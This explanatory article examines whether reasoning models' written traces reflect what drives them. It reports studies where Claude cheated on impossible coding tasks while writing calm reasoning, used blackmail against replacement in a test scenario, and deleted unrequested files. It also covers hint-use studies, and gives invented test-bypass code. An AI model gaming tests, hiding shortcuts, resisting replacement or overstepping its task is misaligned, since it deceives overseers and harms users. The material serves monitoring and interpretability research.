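# Can a model's visible chain of thought look composed while the reasoning behind a shortcut is compromised?

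## What is a chain of thought, and how can it differ from what drives a model?

A chain of thought (CoT), or trace, is the text that a language model writes while it works on a task, before or between its answers and actions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and other developers followed because the extra text makes answers to mathematics, coding and other multi-step problems more accurate.

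People also read the text to judge whether the model went about its task properly. A person or model that reads traces or actions to detect misbehaviour is called a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought alongside their other safety methods. This monitoring works only to the extent that the text reflects the process behind the answer, which it sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which amplifying an internal representation of desperation made the model Claude more likely to cheat, while its written reasoning stayed composed.

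### How a model writes its trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes all the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a large set of numbers, the activations, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

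S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's prompt, S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means joining the new token to the end. The loop is the same for the reasoning and for the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes the point bluntly: reasoning traces "really are just text", which the model sets off with special markers so that other software can send it to a separate channel.

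Each token of the trace is therefore an output of one round and an input to all the later ones. The input role is what makes traces useful. A single round can do only as much work as the layers allow, but a model that writes down an intermediate result can build on it in the next round. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. (Real systems store some activations between rounds to save time, but the store holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the text.)

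Neither role makes the trace a report of the model's reasoning. The person at the whiteboard might do several sums in their head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. Levy and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes 42 from the earlier terms needs all of them, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the program got to 42 because it leaves out the rule. A second program could add ten to each number when writing and subtract ten when reading. It would work just as well, but its list would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value.

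A model reads the prompt as well as its own trace, so its answer may not depend on the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two routes to an answer. Information can go from the prompt into the trace and then to the answer, or it can go directly from the prompt to the answer. In the second case, the trace may still look plausible without being the computation that produced the result. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) similarly notes that later computation can bypass the written steps. In an extreme case recounted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), New York University researchers found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.

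Training does not necessarily make a model's chain of thought match what drives its answer. Developers mostly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a rewarded answer. The reward usually depends on the answer alone. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this objective does not require an accurate self-description. Readers tend to assume accuracy because the text is fluent. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he thought the chances of this training rewarding faithful traces were "not very high".

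Levy and colleagues conclude without qualification that the text is not a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. This is stronger than the findings they cite, many of which show omissions or ignored details in particular set-ups. Korbak and colleagues take a more moderate view that fits the evidence better. Models learn from human writing to use words much as people do, so a reader can usually follow the trace, and a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. But other relevant reasoning can stay in the activations, so the trace may contain only the part that looks harmless.

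### Shortcuts and how researchers describe them

A shortcut is a route to a passing answer that does not do the task as intended. In coding, it is usually a test bypass, which is code that passes the given tests without solving the general problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "visible-test overfitting". *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has a narrower category, "input special-casing", for code that branches on exactly the inputs in the tests. An agent might open the file of test cases, find the expected outputs, and write code that returns them instead of computing them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts that as reward hacking, but does not count merely reading the file. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers the term "cheating", which in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*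 also covers out-of-scope actions such as attacking the system that runs the test.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how success is scored, in training or in a test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this flaw using the "proxy gap", which is the true objective (what the developers want) minus the proxy reward (what they can measure). If a program passes its only test (proxy reward 1) but is useless for everything else (true value close to 0), the gap is close to −1. Reward hacking happens when training or search shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective. The survey explains that the chain of thought isn't protected from this, because a grader that checks only final answers can't distinguish careful deduction from a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

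Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it includes reasoning that is not the model's own or because it leaves out something that was causally important. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against both. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) say that faithfulness can't be measured directly because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. They instead measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. A monitor can still catch a shortcut from an unfaithful trace, such as one that mentions a hard-coded answer but gives a false reason for it.

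Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, take the idea from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who described people playing up the reasons for an outcome they want and playing down the reasons against it. Howe and Carroll stress that this is separate from unfaithfulness. A trace that accurately records biased reasoning can still mislead a monitor.

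### Tone, coherence and soundness

A reader who says that a trace "looks fine" may be responding to its tone, its coherence or its soundness. Tone is whether the writing is calm or agitated, and coherence is whether each step follows from the ones before. A trace is sound if its steps are good grounds for the answer and also caused the model to give it. Here, a composed trace is one that is calm in tone and orderly in its steps, whatever produced it. Readers can check tone and coherence by reading the trace, and they can often check the grounds against the task and the facts. But they can rarely tell from the trace alone whether those grounds caused the answer.

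Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found a way to measure that last part. They cut a trace off after each step, let the model continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. A step's importance, or "advantage", is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once step a is in place. In a trace on a competition geometry problem, two steps read almost alike. Both raise the possibility of an earlier mistake, one in the problem setup and the other in the coordinates of a point. The first had no effect on the probability. The second exposed a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

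Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. The traces came from small models working mainly on mathematics, so the numbers may not carry over to a large coding agent. Picking out the important steps is probably still difficult there, because a sentence that changed the outcome can use nearly the same words as one that did nothing.

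Readability is even weaker evidence of good reasoning. Emmons and colleagues scored traces for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow them, and said explicitly that the score does not measure the quality or correctness of the reasoning. Five reasoning models had average legibility scores between 97% and almost 100% on hard problems, though the sample included only successful attempts and the study was not about shortcuts. Still, if nearly every trace is legible, legibility can't do much to separate good reasoning from bad.

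### Three ways to part, in one example

The following example is invented. A user asks a coding agent for a function that converts any written English date into year-month-day form. The project has a single test, which checks that "7 March 2025" becomes "2025-03-07". After some failed attempts, the agent submits this:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    if text == "7 March 2025":
        return "2025-03-07"
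    return None
```

The function passes the test but fails on every other date. This is a test bypass. The three versions below have the same code and differ only in the trace and the process behind it.

In one version the trace leaves the shortcut out:

> The function should return the date in year-month-day order, which is what the test expects. I have written it and the test now passes, so the task is complete.

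Everything in this trace is true except the claim that the task is complete. The model passed the test by matching the one tested input. The trace is unfaithful because it omits that step, so a monitor that sees only this text has nothing to flag.

In another version the shortcut is on the page, along with a biased argument for it:

> I will return the expected value directly for "7 March 2025", because the test is the clearest statement of what the user needs. Supporting other dates would only add untested behaviour, so the narrow version is more careful.

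The user asked for *any* written date, so the argument fails when compared with the request. The trace might still be faithful. If the model made its choice by giving the test too much weight and the request too little, the text accurately records motivated reasoning. A monitor can see the shortcut here, but it has to evaluate the argument instead of accepting it.

The remaining version gives the shortcut a better excuse:

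> It's unclear from the request whether "March 7, 2025" should also work, so I will return the expected value for the tested date and leave the general parser until that is settled. This keeps the change small and easy to reverse.

A reviewer might disagree with this and still find it reasonable. Suppose researchers rerun the task with the same prompt but turn down one direction in the model's activations, which had grown stronger with each failed attempt. The agent then writes a proper parser. The request was just as vague in both runs, so its vagueness cannot by itself explain the difference. The direction was an unstated driver, an internal factor that changes what the model does but does not appear in the trace. The vagueness may have contributed too, since a choice can have several causes. But the trace leaves out the cause that made the difference between the runs, so a reviewer could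 not find it by rereading the trace.

All three traces are calm. None contains an outburst, a sign of hurry or any mention of the failed attempts, and the second sentence of each follows smoothly from the first. A reader who graded them on tone and coherence would give them similar scores.

The shortcut is visible in the code every time. TestJack's procedure for suspected special-casing is to change the input slightly and rerun the program, and the input "8 March 2025" would expose this function at once. The procedure treats an agent's transcript only as supporting evidence. This makes sense when the output is easy to check, but much of the interest in traces comes from work where the output is hard to check.

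### Raw traces and summaries

The traces above are raw, meaning they show the text exactly as the model wrote it. Users of commercial products often don't see this text. Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publicly reveal the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, do expose theirs, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to users, since it may contain harmful content or private instructions. It recommends showing a summary written by another model instead, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, Gemini returns only the final output by default, but developers can choose to include "thought summaries".

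Even official testers can lack a model's raw reasoning text. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its analysis of cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning. Opus 4.7 varied how much reasoning it wrote for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating.

A summary adds a second process between the reader and the cause of the behaviour. Suppose a summariser reduces the biased argument about the date function to "Implemented date parsing and confirmed that the test passes." The summary omits the shortcut that the raw trace disclosed. A summariser can also smooth out tone, so that the user sees a few calm sentences in place of a frantic trace. Findings about raw traces therefore don't automatically apply to the summaries users see. Emmons and colleagues scored only raw traces for this reason, which limited them to models whose raw traces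 they could obtain.

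## What happened when researchers amplified "desperation" inside Claude?

In the date example, a hypothetical direction in a model's activations grew stronger with each failed attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a real direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to the concept of desperation. It grew stronger as the model failed at a coding task, and the model cheated more when researchers amplified it. In some of the amplified runs, the written reasoning stayed calm. The researchers knew one cause of the extra cheating because they had introduced it, but someone reading an ordinary trace doesn't have that information.

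### How Anthropic found the emotion vectors

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the concept of an emotion. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Moving the activations in a direction means raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions.

Anthropic's team started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They asked Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, about 1,000 stories per emotion according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. Then they fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and looked for the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion.

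Two groups that adapted the method for smaller models describe the arithmetic. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, average the activations over all the stories for an emotion e, which gives μ(e). They then subtract the average over all 171 emotions:

r(e) = μ(e) − (1/171) Σ μ(e′)

This removes whatever the stories have in common regardless of emotion. The next step removes differences that also occur between texts with no emotional content. If p(1), …, p(K) are the main directions in which the activations for neutral texts vary, the emotion vector is

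v(e) = r(e) − Σ (r(e) · p(k)) p(k)

with the sum running over all K directions. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, skip the first subtraction but do the second in the same way. Both groups use enough directions to cover half of the variation in the neutral texts. The result may still contain more than the emotion. Stories about desperate people also tend to involve deadlines and a lack of alternatives, and the arithmetic can't separate those from desperation if they nearly always occur together.

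A vector made from stories might respond only to emotional vocabulary. Anthropic ran the vectors over a large and varied set of documents and found that each responded most strongly to passages about its own emotion, but a vocabulary detector would do the same. A better test used a message in which a user reports taking some Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers changed only the dose, which in The Decoder's account went from 500 to 16,000 milligrams. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector less active. The wording was no more emotional at the higher dose, so the vectors were responding to something about the danger.

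The emotion vectors also influenced what the model chose. Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, some appealing and some repugnant. It tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Amplifying one of those vectors while the model read an option made it favour that option more.

### The list-summing task

Anthropic then gave the model coding tasks with requirements that no program could meet without cheating. In the case it describes in most detail, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit.

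Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector was low during this attempt and rose after each later failure. Claude then worked out that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property that allowed a much faster calculation. The vector spiked while Claude considered this shortcut and subsided once the fast version passed the tests.

Anthropic's post doesn't name the property, but even spacing would be enough. In a list such as 2, 4, 6, 8, the total is the number of items multiplied by the average of the first and last. An invented function that relies on this might read:

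```python
def fast_sum(numbers):
    return len(numbers) * (numbers[0] + numbers[-1]) / 2
```

It correctly returns 20 for that list, and it takes no longer for a million numbers than for four. For the list 1, 2, 10, it returns 16.5, but the correct total is 13. This is a test bypass, but it is less obvious than the date function because the code contains none of the tested inputs. A reviewer who saw it next to an orderly explanation of the formula could easily mistake it for a clever optimisation.

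### What steering changed

The vector's rise and fall is only a correlation, since repeated failure could have caused both the high reading and the cheating. To test whether the vector itself contributed, Anthropic used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, to see how behaviour changes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write their version as

h ← h + s‖h‖v̂

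where h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, ‖h‖ is its length, v̂ is the emotion vector scaled to a length of one, and s is the dose. A positive dose pushes towards the emotion and a negative dose pushes away from it. If the vector is at right angles to the current activations, a dose of 0.2 turns them by about 11 degrees. The prompt and the trained model stay exactly as they were.

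Anthropic steered the model's activations on a set of impossible coding tasks. The model cheated more when steered towards "desperate" or away from "calm", and less when steered towards "calm". Steering towards "calm" also disturbs the activations, so the drop in cheating is evidence against the explanation that any disturbance makes a model code worse and therefore cheat more.

Turning "calm" down and turning "desperate" up increased cheating by the same amount, but they affected the written reasoning very differently. With "calm" turned down, the reasoning contained outbursts in capitals ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."), the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" and a loud celebration when the tests passed. With "desperate" turned up, the reasoning in some cases had no visible emotional markers, and Anthropic describes it as "composed and methodical". A monitor looking for agitation would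 have missed those cases.

It isn't clear why the tone differed so much. One guess is that the "calm" direction affects both writing style and choices, while the "desperate" direction mainly affects choices. Subtracting "calm" would then break up the even tone Claude learned in training.

Steering also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail. In a test using fictional company emails, the model learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. These rates don't apply to the released model, which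 rarely blackmails anyone.

Some other vectors had less predictable effects on blackmail. Turning "nervous" down increased it, perhaps because the model hesitated less, so reducing agitation inside the model does not always improve its behaviour. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

### How far the result reaches

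Steering shows what a direction can do when researchers amplify or suppress it, which they don't do in an ordinary run. The cases where steering *reduced* misbehaviour are better evidence about ordinary runs. If steering away from "desperate" and toward "calm" lowers the blackmail rate from 22% to 0%, the model's ordinary state was probably contributing to the 22%. But adding "calm" might introduce a new influence instead of removing an old one.

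The calm text is also less surprising because the researchers amplified "desperation" artificially. In an ordinary run, a high "desperate" reading has causes in the conversation, such as a series of failed tests, and the model can mention them. In a steered run, part of the reading comes from the researchers' intervention, so the model has no event in the conversation to cite for that part.

Anthropic writes "in some cases" in its post but gives no count, so the phrase could mean a third of the runs or a handful. Even one clear case refutes the idea that a strong internal push always affects the tone. But nobody can estimate from the phrase how many calm traces have such a push behind them.

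Anthropic found that emotion vectors are mostly "local". They represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is producing or about to produce, which doesn't fit the picture of a model that stays secretly desperate for an hour while it writes calmly. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own situation at the end. A high reading can therefore reflect someone else's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first responded to emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair.

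Finally, a model can write in a calm tone and still disclose its shortcut. For example, it could state that every test list has the same property and that its code will rely on it. Anthropic reported that emotional markers were missing from the text, which doesn't show that the shortcut was missing too. The steered runs are closest to the version of the date example with the reasonable-sounding excuse, where a reader could see the shortcut but not the factor that tipped the model towards it. They are good evidence that an unstated factor influenced the model, but much weaker evidence that it hid the shortcut.

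### Readings from a model that nobody steered

Later in April 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected partners. The card describes the activity of the emotion vectors during ordinary runs in which the model failed repeatedly at a task.

In one run, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that was unprovable as stated. The "desperate" vector climbed while the model made genuine attempts, writing "ugh" and saying several times that it was stuck. The vector dropped when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem, with the free variables set to zero. The model went over this version 56 times, and the vector spiked again when it briefly doubted that the approach would work. By the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors were rising, and the model confidently presented an incorrect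 proof.

In another run, a tool the model needed returned no output over 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, while the "desperate" vector built up slowly. The model wrote "# This is getting desperate" in a code comment.

Anthropic noted that in such runs the text frequently reflected the negative emotion too, and that the vectors sometimes rose before reward hacking. Calm text alongside a strong "desperate" signal may therefore be less common in ordinary runs than the steering experiment might suggest. But "frequently" is as imprecise as "in some cases", and the two reports concern different models.

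The failed proof also shows that the timing of a reading matters. Someone who saw only the last part of that run would find a confident tone and reassuring emotion vectors. The desperate part was over because the model had already settled for less than the task required.

The same system card also describes a case where making the model calmer made it less safe. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. The pleasant emotions also reduced how often the model stopped to think before acting. Anthropic suspects that they push the model to act at once, while the unpleasant ones push it to stop and consider the risks.

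This is consistent with the coding result, because a model that has failed the same test many times faces a different problem from a model about to run a careless command, and the same steering could help with one and worsen the other. But it means a high "calm" reading isn't a general sign of sound reasoning.

Anthropic has continued to measure emotion representations. Its *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on these representations when the model faces questions about its own circumstances, but the section is part of the model's welfare assessment rather than the tests for cheating.

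### Desperation, or running out of options?

The steering results show that the direction affects cheating, but not that "desperation" is the right name for it. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are and how many options remain. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate people would pick up part of this representation. The label "desperation" would then come from how people describe the situation the model is responding to.

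Peiris's account, that the vectors were tracking whether the model had a way forward, fits the failed proof well. The "desperate" vector dropped when the model found a path it could follow, even though the path was bad, and the "satisfied" vector rose even though the answer was wrong. Someone who prefers the emotional reading could reply that people also feel relief at bad solutions, so the episode doesn't settle which reading is right.

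Peiris also treats the calm cheating as evidence that desperation wasn't driving the behaviour, arguing that amplifying desperation should otherwise have produced visibly desperate behaviour. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an internal factor can affect a choice without affecting the style of the text, just as a person under pressure can cut a corner and write a neat report about it. Peiris later writes that desperation steering changed the tone but not the behaviour, whereas Anthropic reported the reverse for the composed cases.

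Peiris does suggest a useful test using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many narrow features without starting from a list of human emotions. Researchers could apply it to the episodes of task failure and check whether features linked to reward hacking become active before, during or after the rise in "desperate". If they come first or at the same time, desperation would look more like a by-product of the situation than a cause of the cheating. The result would help explain ordinary runs, but it could not overturn the finding that steering along the "desperate" direction changed what the model did.

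How unfaithful the calm traces were depends partly on what the "desperation" vector represents. If it mostly represents a lack of options, a trace containing "every general solution is too slow" describes the relevant factor in neutral words. If it represents something closer to an emotional state, the same sentence leaves that state out. In the steered runs, however, the researchers made the signal stronger than the situation warranted, so on either reading a plain description of the situation would not explain the extra cheating.

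### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Anthropic calls what it found "functional emotions", which it defines as patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by underlying representations of emotion concepts. The company says this does not show that Claude feels anything. The Decoder reports that people on social media still criticised the paper for treating a technical function as a human experience.

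In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust defends the functional definition by comparing it with memory. People say a laptop has memory, meaning it stores information for later use, and nobody takes this to mean that it experiences remembering. Rust still thinks a different word would have avoided confusion, but that a better one is hard to find.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross have a more basic objection. They accept that a system without a body or conscious feelings could in principle have emotions, but it would have to interpret situations flexibly, and its emotions would then have to reorganise how it processes things. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes persist for a while and then fade. They argue that Claude's emotion vectors alter its output the way any other context does.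 They also point out that brain studies have not found one consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a consistent "afraid" vector looks to them like knowledge of the concept of fear. In their view, Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts, which fall short of functional emotions.

The objection's point about concepts is hard to dismiss, since the vectors come from stories about fictional characters and respond to other people's emotions as readily as to Claude's own situation. Its claim that the vectors do not change how the model processes things is more open to question, because steering with emotion vectors in the Mythos Preview experiments changed how often the model deliberated before it acted. This effect falls far short of the lasting, wide-ranging changes that Goldenberg and Gross describe, but it is closer to a faster decision than to a change of wording.

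Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, separates these issues using four conditions that philosophers have proposed for saying that a model represents something. The representation should be accurate, coherent, consistent across subjects and used by the model. Zare finds that steering gives strong evidence of use. Coherence has partial support, because related emotions have similar vectors, and consistency across subjects is not yet established. Accuracy doesn't apply in the usual way, since an emotion can be fitting or unfitting but not true or false. The evidence of use shows only a causal effect on behaviour, not the joint effects on attention, memory and readiness to act that an emotion normally has.

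The finding about calm traces still holds despite these objections, because it depends only on the causal effect. Researchers amplified a direction, the model cheated more, and in some cases the text gave no emotional sign of it. This would be true whatever they had called the direction. The objections do weaken explanations of the cheating that rely on human psychology, such as the idea that the model panicked and hid its panic. They also make it riskier to predict from a vector's name alone what it will do in a new setting, which matters for Anthropic's suggestion that spikes in "desperate" could serve as a warning.

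### Tests in other models

Researchers have found similar vectors in other models, but the experiments so far have not tested the central result. van der Ben and colleagues extracted emotion vectors from two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They checked whether the main axis along which the vectors differ matches human ratings of valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

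Arousal, or how agitated an emotion is, came out less clearly. Its correlation with the second axis reached 0.66 in Sonnet 4.5. In the small models, it was at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus but reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma. The choice of stories therefore affects what the vectors capture, which supports the worry that a "desperate" vector might contain details of the stories as well as the emotion. The group left steering for future work.

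*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested steering in nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering towards an emotion increased its activation in all nine, as intended, but this doesn't show that steering leads to cheating.

The tasks most similar to Anthropic's coding tasks are in *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026). Usman gave two small Qwen models tasks that were impossible under the stated rules, including one to add up a list in a fixed amount of time regardless of its length. After its first attempt, the smaller model (0.8 billion parameters) received one of eight follow-up messages in different emotional tones. It used words associated with shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs after the "pressure" message and in none of 20 after the "calm" message.

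The pressure message told the model that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so this apparent support may show only that the model acted on that permission. Messages that applied stress without such explicit permission had weaker effects, with shortcut words in 3 of 20 runs for urgency, 2 for threats and none for shame. Usman also detected shortcuts by searching the final response for phrases such as "special-case", which would miss the quiet shortcuts at issue here. After the message about senior leaders watching, the model used no such phrases, yet it passed all the hidden tests in 9 of 20 runs of supposedly impossible tasks, probably by ignoring the stated rules.

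Usman's steering had opposite effects in the two models. In the larger model, which has 2 billion parameters, steering towards "pressure" raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to 44.8%. In the smaller model, contrary to expectation, "pressure" lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%, and "calm" raised it to 27.2%. The test had only four multiple-choice questions, so both results are weak evidence.

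In a study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, "calm" and "desperate" had almost the same effect, which might seem to count against Anthropic's finding. They steered a 4-billion-parameter security model on 171 hacking exercises with exact answers. Over ten runs each, "calm" raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points and "desperate" by 2.0. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so the true effects may be zero.

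The study measured how many exercises the model solved, not whether it cheated, and extended thinking was off. Two directions could easily have similar effects on success but opposite effects on cheating. So the study isn't evidence for or against the claim about calm traces.

It does give reasons for caution. The first run with "calm" showed a gain of 6.4 points, about three times the eventual estimate, so a few runs can be misleading. And "patient", whose vector is very similar to that of "calm", produced a gain of only 0.4 points. A proper replication of Anthropic's result would need a coding task with a loophole, a model whose raw trace researchers can read, and enough runs to count how many shortcuts came with calm text.

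## How often do models leave a shortcut out of their written reasoning?

Anthropic's steering experiment produced calm traces but no count of them. Researchers have counted a simpler kind of omission. They put a hint in the prompt and, when the model uses it, check whether the trace mentions the hint. Published disclosure rates range from under 2% to about 90%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers run the test differently.

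### How the hint test works

A model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then answers the same question with a hint added, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours option C. The researchers keep only the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, because the hint probably caused the switch. Then they count how many of those traces mention the hint:

disclosure rate = (switches whose trace mentions the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted option)

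Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and every question comes with a hint pointing to a wrong option. With the hints, 60 answers stay the same, 30 switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to another option. The written reasoning mentions the hint in 9 of the 30 switches to the hinted option, so the disclosure rate is 30%. In the other 21, the model used the hint without mentioning it. That rate of undisclosed use can be reported as 70% of the switches to the hinted option or 21% of all questions.

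The 10 stray switches show that some answers change between runs for reasons unrelated to the hint. If they were spread evenly over the two options that were neither hinted nor the original answer, each option got five, so about five of the 30 switches to the hinted option would probably have happened anyway. The model had no influence to disclose in those five, and without them the rate is 9 out of 25, or 36%.

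Researchers often choose hints that point to wrong answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) explains that a model given a correct hint might have answered correctly from its own knowledge, whereas choosing a hinted wrong answer is direct evidence that the hint influenced it.

The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

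### Two reasoning models and six kinds of hint

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 were not reasoning models, so training on long chains of thought might still have fixed the problem. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of hint: someone's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern, metadata containing an answer, grading code that gave the answer away, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

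| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, on average | 25% | 39% |
| More concerning kinds, on average | 20% | 29% |
| Unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

The middle row comes from The Decoder's account of the study. Neither model was consistently more open about breaking rules. Claude mentioned unauthorised access about twice as often as R1, but its average for the concerning hints is lower than R1's, so it must have mentioned at least one other concerning kind of hint less than 20% of the time.

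Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Disclosure was also lower on harder questions.

The team then tried to raise the rate by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems. They expected these problems to make Claude rely more on its trace, which would make the trace more likely to mention a hint. Disclosure did rise at first, by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on the other relative to its starting rate. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA despite further training.

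Another experiment is closer to the case of a coding agent that learns to beat its tests. The team trained Claude in environments with flawed scoring, which rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the environments, its written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic gives the example of a medical question that asks which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that points to fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct and never mentions the hint. In other traces, the model abruptly switches from the factual option to the rewarded one without justification. A careful reader could notice the switch without knowing any medicine, but would need some medical knowledge to dispute the explanation for fish.

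The researchers set out to teach the model this behaviour, so the 99% figure doesn't measure a natural rate of cheating. The 2% figure is more informative. The reward depended on choosing the hinted option, so the training gave the model no incentive to mention the hint. But the tasks were multiple-choice quizzes, which Anthropic notes were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. Harder tasks might require models to write out more of their real reasoning.

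### Why other researchers get higher rates

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and the same six categories of hint. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 35,856 runs with a hint. They acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those 10,276 runs, a disclosure rate of 69.7%, which is far above either of Anthropic's averages. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

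DeepSeek R1 disclosed its use of hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the R1 served online may have changed, and the judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. The first effect could be large. In the unauthorised-access hint, for example, Anthropic's version let the model decide whether to use the information, while Young's told the model to use it, and an instruction is harder to leave unmentioned than a piece of information.

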